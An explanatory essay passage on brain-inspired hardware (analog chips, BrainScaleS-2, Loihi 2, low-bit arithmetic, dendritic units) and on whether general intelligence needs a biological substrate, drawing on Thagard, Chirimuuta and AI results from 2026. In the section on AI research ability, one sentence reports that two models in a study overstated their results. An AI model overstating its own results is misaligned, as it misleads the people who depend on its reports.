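Analog in-memory chips do multiplication inside the memory. In 2023 IBM researchers described one with 35 million phase-change devices, which store weights as the conductance of a small piece of material. Five of these chips ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights almost as accurately as software did. Their best sustained efficiency was 12.4 trillion operations per joule. The specifications of Nvidia's digital Rubin chip imply about 19 trillion at 4 bits, though that is a peak rating for a much newer chip. Analog designs have to compete with digital hardware that is improving quickly, and converters between analog and digital signals still use much of the energy that analog arithmetic saves.

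### Analog neurons trained on their own hardware

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, represents neurons with analog circuits whose voltages rise and fall like a cell's, but about a thousand times faster. Manufacturing variations make the circuits differ slightly from one another, so weights that suit an ideal neuron work less well on the chip.

The Heidelberg researchers and their collaborators dealt with this by training the network with the chip in the loop. The chip processes an example, and a conventional computer records the circuits' voltages and spikes, uses them to calculate how each weight should change, and writes the new weights to the chip. After many repetitions, the weights compensate for that chip's faults. In results from 2022, the network recognised about 97% of small images of handwritten digits, with less than one spike per hidden neuron for each image. It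 handled up to 85,000 images a second while the chip drew less than 200 milliwatts, or about 2.4 microjoules an image.

That sparse firing puts BrainScaleS-2 in the range where spiking saves energy, though on a very easy task. The method also partly answers Hinton's worry about learning on analog hardware. Because the computer measures what the chip did, it needs only a reasonable model of the chip, not a perfect one. But it also needs access to the chip's internal voltages, which would be much harder to record on a chip with billions of weights.

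### Fewer bits

Mainstream chips resemble synapses most in their low precision, although engineers adopted it for their own reasons. Halving the number of bits halves the data to move and cuts the energy of a digital multiplication to about a quarter. Olin-Ammentorp notes that language models now run with 4-bit weights, close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse.

A rounded model's accuracy depends on the rounding method. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights on six sets of questions, where guessing would score about 37.5. The original model averaged 77.3. Rounding both weights and signals to 6 bits lowered the score to 75.9, but at 4 bits it fell to 39.4. A few unusually large signals caused most of this drop by stretching the scale so far that most other values rounded to nearly the same number. Mixing the signals before rounding spreads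 out these extremes. The eight-step spiking version mixes its signals this way. It scored 72.5, with spike counts that carry about as much information as a 4-bit number.

Weights tolerate rounding better than signals do. In the model for Loihi 2, using 8 bits for weights lowered the average score by 0.2%, and using 8 bits for signals as well lowered it by 2.9%. Using 16 bits for signals caused no loss.

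When Murmann reviewed the field in 2021, training an AI model required floating-point numbers of at least about 8 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the arithmetic in training its V3 model in 2024. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights mainly in a 4-bit format and matched the accuracy of 8-bit training. In this format, small groups of numbers share a scale. The computer also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, because rounding to 4 bits would otherwise erase tiny corrections.

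### Units with dendrites

An ordinary artificial neuron adds all its inputs and applies its function f once. A dendritic unit has K branches, each of which forms its own weighted sum and applies f before the unit adds the results:

h = f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + f(w_K·x + b_K).

Some researchers expected units with dendritic branches to learn more than ordinary ones. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* tested this by comparing networks with equal numbers of weights. A layer of 8 ordinary units receiving 8 signals has 64 weights. A layer of 4 units with four branches each, receiving 4 signals, also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In general, K branches per unit allow the number of units to fall by a factor of √K.

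The main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard network for classifying photographs. Networks with dendritic units learned about as well as ordinary ones with the same number of weights. They kept this accuracy with as few as a quarter of the units, each with 16 branches, and the result held after the researchers removed 85% of the weights. Having fewer units means fewer signals to send between layers and store in memory. This could save energy, because fetching numbers can take some 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

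The saving is limited because the dendritic network has just as many weights to fetch. The design would help most where signals make up most of the traffic, as the stored conversations did when the B300 served sixteen users, and least on a machine that fetches a large model's weights for one user. Each signal also has to reach more branches within a layer, which takes back part of the gain. The evidence comes from accuracy tests and calculations of the communication required, without energy measurements on a chip. For a brain, the calculations suggest that dendrites save a good deal of wiring, which supports the idea that they are partly a way to reduce the resources needed for communication.

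### Chips that draw samples from heat

A few companies want to use the random motion of electrons in place of a random number generator. In 2025 Normal Computing and its collaborators published measurements from a board with eight connected noisy circuits. The circuits' fluctuations produced samples from a bell-curve distribution that the engineers had set, and a computer could use those samples to calculate the inverse of a small matrix. The team predicted an advantage over GPUs for much larger machines.

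Extropic, another company, estimated in the same year that its design could match a GPU on a simple image-generating task with about 10,000 times less energy. It had built and tested some of the random circuits, but the comparison came from an analysis of a complete system that did not yet exist. The seven-fold error for Loihi 2 arose in scaling from one working chip to 24, so a projection from components warrants even more caution.

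### Why GPUs still run most leading AI

Almost all leading models run on GPUs or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs, which are built around dense multiplication. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an algorithm wins because it suits existing hardware. Neural networks trained by backpropagation are the usual example. GPUs were designed for computer graphics, and their many parallel multipliers happened to be good at the matrix arithmetic these networks need. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this match let companies train models on most of the available written language in years instead of millennia. Each success then brought money for chips and software designed around the same arithmetic.

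The experiments on Loihi 2 show how hard it can be to run a model that existing hardware and software don't suit. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level programs for the chip's neurons, replace a standard function with a lookup table and adapt a well-known method for calculating inverse square roots to the chip's simpler arithmetic. They couldn't directly compare the same model on the Jetson, because the Jetson didn't support the software that the model's GPU version relied on. Outsiders need to join Intel's research community to get Loihi 2's software.

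Scale is an equally large problem. Holding 370 million weights took 24 Loihi 2 chips, or about 15 million weights per chip. At that density, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need roughly 180,000 chips, compared with six Rubin packages. Even if all 128 billion of Hala Point's synapses held a weight, Kimi K3 would fill 22 such machines.

The hardware lottery is probably not the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues and *STEP* based their comparisons on specialised hardware, not GPUs, and spiking networks still used more energy unless their spikes were rare. More investment in neuromorphic chips wouldn't change the fact that seven spikes can require seven memory fetches. Mainstream AI has also adopted neural ideas that work on its own hardware. Besides low precision, many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a small network selects which parts of the model to use for each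 token. This leaves most of the weights idle, as in a brain, but in large blocks that a GPU can skip efficiently.

### A different target for neural inspiration

Olin-Ammentorp is more hopeful about the field. Industry is already improving multiplication as fast as it can, so he thinks neuromorphic engineers should stop competing on MACs and work instead on dense, cheap memory built into the processor, learning during use, and avoiding conversions between analog and digital signals. He compares large AI models to airliners, which didn't replace the carrier pigeon for delivering one small parcel. Birds kept that job until engineers developed drones.

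Small devices offer the best evidence for his view. The audio result shows a gain where batching is least useful. Xu and colleagues describe Speck, a chip that combines a camera-like sensor with a spiking processor. It draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. A coin-sized battery holding two-thirds of a watt-hour would run it on those tasks for between about two days and almost six weeks, but would run a data-centre GPU for only a few seconds.

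Memory is also a promising target, but not only for neuromorphic engineers. NorthPole and Exstill's design both keep weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, without copying spikes or neurons.

Learning during use has made the least progress so far. Engineers can protect important weights from change, add new parts to a network, or mix invented examples of old material into the training, but Olin-Ammentorp finds that no method yet updates a large model both selectively and efficiently. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes a mechanism that AI models mostly lack. Synapses strengthen or weaken for 10 to 100 milliseconds after recent activity, separately from the lasting changes that store memories. A chip with memory at each connection could imitate both kinds of change without moving the weights. Researchers still need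 a rule for how each connection should change, and better hardware alone would not provide one.

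## Whether general intelligence needs a biological substrate

Engineers who imitate neurons copy a few features, such as spikes or local memory, and leave out most of the chemistry and irregularity. They assume that intelligence depends on how a system's parts are organised, not on what the parts are made of. Philosophers call this substrate independence. Some also apply it to consciousness, which is a separate question.

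### The argument from universal computation

Substrate independence grew out of functionalism, which defines mental states by the part they play in a system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares this with defining a heart as anything that pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses seem to share some mental states although their nervous systems differ greatly (*Multiple Realizability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If so, a type of mental state can't be identical to one type of brain state.

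All of Putnam's animals are living things, however. Extending the argument to computers takes four more steps:

1. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. As far as anyone knows, some such machine can carry out any procedure that a person can spell out step by step.
2. One of these machines is universal, which means that it can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape.
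3. A brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows laws that a computer can calculate.
4. With enough time and memory, a computer could therefore work out how a brain would respond to any input, and respond the same way.

The third step is the least certain. Voltages in a brain vary continuously, while a computer stores each value to a limited number of digits. But those voltages are noisy, so the computer's rounding errors only have to be smaller than the noise. A simulation would still diverge from the brain it copied, because one extra spike can change the activity of a whole network. An extra spike would change the brain's own activity just as much, without making it less intelligent.

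Polger and Shapiro (2023) raise a different objection in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, which is that a computer model of something doesn't show that the thing is a computer. We can model how digestion turns inputs into outputs, for example, but we don't conclude that stomachs compute. This is a good reason to doubt that brains are literally computers. It matters less to whether intelligence needs a biological brain, because a simulated mathematician who writes out a proof has produced a real proof, even though a simulated stomach digests no food.

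### Time, energy and size

A Turing machine has unlimited tape, power and time, but real hardware does not, which matters for simulating a brain. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives figures for the computation required. A model of a neuron that tracks its ion currents takes about 1,200 floating-point operations for each millisecond of activity, while a simpler model takes 13. Simulating 86 billion neurons in real time, ignoring their branches, would therefore take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the first model and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the second.

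A computer performing a billion operations a second would need over three years to simulate one second of brain activity with the first model, and 13 days with the second. It might count as generally intelligent, since the definition sets no limit on speed, but it would be too slow for tasks such as crossing a road. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds that even if silicon can support thinking in principle, a given arrangement of silicon parts may do so inefficiently or not at all.

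### Thagard's argument from energy

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that these omissions undermine substrate independence. His argument runs:

1. Any real system that processes information needs energy to do so.
2. Energy, in turn, depends on the material that supplies and uses it.
3. So the processing of information depends on the material too.
4. Substrate independence must then be wrong.

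The first premise is true because every working brain or computer needs power. The second is also true in the sense that matters to Thagard. A joule is the same whether it comes from glucose or a power station, but neurons and transistors need different energy supplies and use different amounts of energy for the same job.

The problem begins with the third step. Thagard takes "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A, and he accepts that A may depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 24 on paper, on an abacus and on a chip. The time and energy differ enormously, but the answer is 408 each time. Substrate independence concerns which results a system can reach, so examples in which only the time and energy change don't refute it.

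Thagard's best point, though, is that a system can be impossible in practice if it needs too much time or energy. An animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten, and people stop using a computer that needs more electricity than they can supply. A neural network built out of toilet paper, his example, would be too slow, fragile and power-hungry to be useful. Whether a particular substrate is too slow or uses too much energy for a particular task has to be measured. Silicon is efficient enough for writing text, because even the largest language models use roughly as much energy per word as a person does.

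Thagard also rejected the argument from gradual replacement, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon copies one at a time until nothing biological remains. He objected that chips are too big to fit among neurons and run on a different timescale and a different kind of power. He compared the idea with artificial hearts, which after decades of work still served only as temporary replacements. These are serious obstacles to repairing a brain with chips, but a machine that thinks on its own doesn't have to connect to living neurons.

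Some later writers have taken the argument further than Thagard did. *Life as Plasmas* (2026), for example, credits him with falsifying the idea that only organisation matters. Thagard concluded only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and said this did not make AI impossible.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, who defend the view that computation is independent of its medium, answer such arguments by distinguishing a computation from its physical implementations. The material of each implementation determines its speed, heat and energy use, but different materials can carry out the same computation, just as light or sound can carry the same Morse code message.

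Sandberg had questioned the link between the energy use of brains and AI before Thagard wrote. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who estimated in 2015 that a computer with the human mind's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of what humanity was using. Sandberg replied that a machine need not copy the brain's billions of firings to do the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer works on the list directly. Language models, which write fluently on far less power than Krauss expected, have since supported his view.

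### Whether a brain's abilities can move to another material

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, builds a more careful argument on Thagard's. She sets aside what is possible in principle. She calls an ability practically independent of its medium if a formal description of the system can account for everything the system is known to do, and if people could run that description on a fundamentally different material with the resources they could realistically have.

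Chirimuuta argues that brains fail this test because evolution was short of resources. An arm that signals only by being up or down conveys one bit. An arm whose exact angle matters conveys more, up to the limit of what an observer can distinguish, but this code is harder to transfer to another object. A digital computer ignores most of its physical properties and uses energy to stop them interfering, for instance by running fans. *The case against medium independence* (2024) also describes this use of energy. Chirimuuta thinks that evolution couldn't sustain such waste, so cells came to use their chemistry as well as their voltages to process information. Neurons carry a whole range of chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce what these do without the original chemistry.

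This explains well why brains are hard to copy, but it doesn't show how much of their chemistry a copy would need. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about this, and cites a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which a very simplified model of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. Some of the molecular activity in a neuron may also have little to do with thinking, because cells need chemistry to stay alive.

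She suggests estimating whether a detailed simulation would merely strain today's energy supply or need resources on a cosmic scale. A rough estimate can start from Feng and Du's claim that a complete model of one neuron needs tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables each, 86 billion neurons have 4.3 × 10¹⁵. If the computer updates each variable a thousand times a second, using ten operations per update, it performs 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At Rubin's rating for 64-bit numbers, that takes about 1.3 million chips and 2.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the chemistry needs a million updates a second, the power rises to 2.3 terawatts, more than half of the world's electricity use.

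A detailed simulation could be anything from very expensive to infeasible, depending on which details matter. Another obstacle is that nobody knows the right values for all the variables it would include.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means a system that approximates the brain's algorithms and has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. If such a system can learn and do what a capable adult can, it is generally intelligent by a definition based on performance, so her conclusion does not rule out general intelligence in silicon.

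### Irregular parts as the source of intelligence

Feng and Du make the stronger claim that intelligence itself comes from the noise and irregularity that digital circuits remove. They ask whether the limits of current AI come from "a fundamental misconception about the nature of intelligence itself". To reach general intelligence, they recommend combining analog and digital circuits in a way that uses noise and variety.

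According to *Questioning computationalism*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that neurons may need to compete for energy, like workers who have to earn their food, for intelligence to arise. The essay recounts an initial reply that software can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades by selecting among varied candidate solutions, but goes on to take the idea more seriously.

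Feng and Du need evidence that irregular hardware is essential, which experiments with software-generated noise can't provide. Three kinds of result would count against them:

- a precise digital system that matched people at the tasks they think need noise, such as creative work
- a simulation of a brain circuit that did as well with uniform parts as with irregular ones
- a series of otherwise identical systems whose abilities did not improve as their parts became more varied.

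Defenders could answer the first result by saying that the digital system used random numbers. But they would then be claiming that intelligence needs variation, which software can supply, rather than irregular parts.

In early 2026, Feng and Du wrote that AI's creativity merely recombines its training data, that AI generalises poorly to unfamiliar cases, and that it can't keep learning after training. This list makes the claim easier to test, and the year's results bear on all three weaknesses.

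### What digital systems had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). A computer can check all 17 million lines of the proof. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled another famous problem, about the difficulty of computing a quantity called the permanent (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

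Such proofs are hard to describe as recombined training data, unless all mathematics is recombination. Alpöge did guide the model's approach until near the end, and the model had learned from centuries of human mathematics. It depended on brains as a student depends on teachers, but that doesn't suggest that its reasoning needed living cells.

AI systems also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but open-ended research is harder for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) report that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions,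 but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

The weakness varies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

AI's weaker results are improving too quickly to blame on digital hardware. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. Both figures come from models on digital chips, so digital hardware can't explain why the earlier models failed more often.

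Practice probably explains more. A program can check a proof or test code automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Nobody can check as easily whether a research idea was worth pursuing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which fits this account.

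It is less clear whether these systems think as people do. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call deep networks the most plausible artificial examples so far of sophisticated mental functions in a material other than brain tissue. Other researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models, and found that these states seem to affect the grammar of what the models write. But people and language models could still produce similar sentences through different processes.

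McGrath and Russin also argue that studying brains is still useful if intelligence is substrate independent. Chess is the same game with plastic pieces or with coconuts on a beach, but someone who didn't know the rules could infer from the plastic set that the eight small identical pieces probably move alike. Neuroscience can give engineers similar clues even if they never use a living cell.

### Learning from little data

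People still learn from far less data than AI models do. A child who hears 10,000 to 30,000 words a day, a plausible range for many families, hears roughly 37 to 110 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as many.

Comparing a language model's training text with the words a ten-year-old has heard exaggerates the gap in one way, because the model also learned law, medicine, programming and many languages, which no ten-year-old knows. A model needs much less text to learn basic grammar. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, research teams trained language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child might hear. On the organisers' tests, the best entry outscored models trained on trillions of words. It ran on ordinary digital hardware, so better training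 methods closed part of the gap. But these small models were trained on the same text many times, and they couldn't hold a conversation or solve problems as a child can.

Machines can also learn some skills faster than people. Sandberg noted in 2016 that one program had used 1.6 billion snippets of text to learn in 85 minutes how to complete analogies, a skill that takes children years. A machine can make up for learning little from each sentence by reading quickly.

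Children might do better because their senses give them much more information than words do. A child awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits by the age of ten, at Cannell's figure of a million bits a second after compression. Fifteen trillion tokens at 15 bits each come to about the same. Sensory information can't be the whole explanation, though, because children born blind learn to talk without seeing what the words refer to.

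Inherited structure probably explains more of it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. The brain's synapses can store at least 59 terabytes, some 75,000 times as much, so genes can't specify the strength of each connection. They can provide a layout, rules for learning, and an early interest in faces and voices. An artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to produce some of the structure that a child inherits. It may be fairer to compare a child with a trained model, which can often learn a new word or task from a few examples in its instructions.

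A child also chooses what to learn from by dropping things, asking questions and trying again, while a model in its main phase of training is given whatever text comes next. Olin-Ammentorp emphasises this difference for machines in unfamiliar places, which have to test their guesses by acting.

The amount of data a learner needs depends on where it starts and how it learns, and a digital computer can reproduce both if someone can describe them. A brain and a chip that began with the same structure and followed the same learning rule would need the same amount of data, though one might use more energy. Hardware matters indirectly, by making some learning rules impractical for engineers to try. If researchers copied a brain's learning rule accurately into software and the software still needed much more data than the brain, that would be evidence that hardware plays a more direct role. Nobody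 knows the brain's rule well enough to do that yet.

### Learning while working

People learn continuously, with no separate training period. They can use a fact seconds after hearing it, and Olin-Ammentorp describes how the brain combines it with older knowledge over hours of sleep and builds skills over days or months. An employee in their second year at a company is more useful than a newcomer, mainly because of what they have learned on the job.

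An AI agent can imitate part of this by keeping notes and rereading them. Notes work well for facts, such as where a customer's files are, but badly for skills. Someone who had to reread a manual before every sentence would never become fluent in a language. A skill has to go into the weights, which is difficult because each weight contributes to many abilities. Training a network on something new therefore often damages what it could already do.

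Hardware plays a larger part here than in the first phase of learning. Data centres are efficient because many users share one set of weights. If a model with 400 gigabytes of weights served 100 people at once and learned separately from each, the chips would have to fetch 40 terabytes at every step instead of 400 gigabytes. Engineers can reduce the amount of data fetched by giving each user a small set of extra weights on top of the shared ones, but this limits how much the model can change.

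A brain avoids these extra fetches because it stores memory in its synapses, and a silicon chip with local memory could avoid them too. Another reason companies keep weights fixed is that they test a model before releasing it and can't be sure how it will behave after users retrain it.

Continual learning is therefore the strongest remaining item on Feng and Du's list, but it gives little support to their explanation. A noisy chip would also have to learn new things without losing old ones. Randomly failing synapses helped Schug and colleagues' networks do this, but those synapses were simulated in software.
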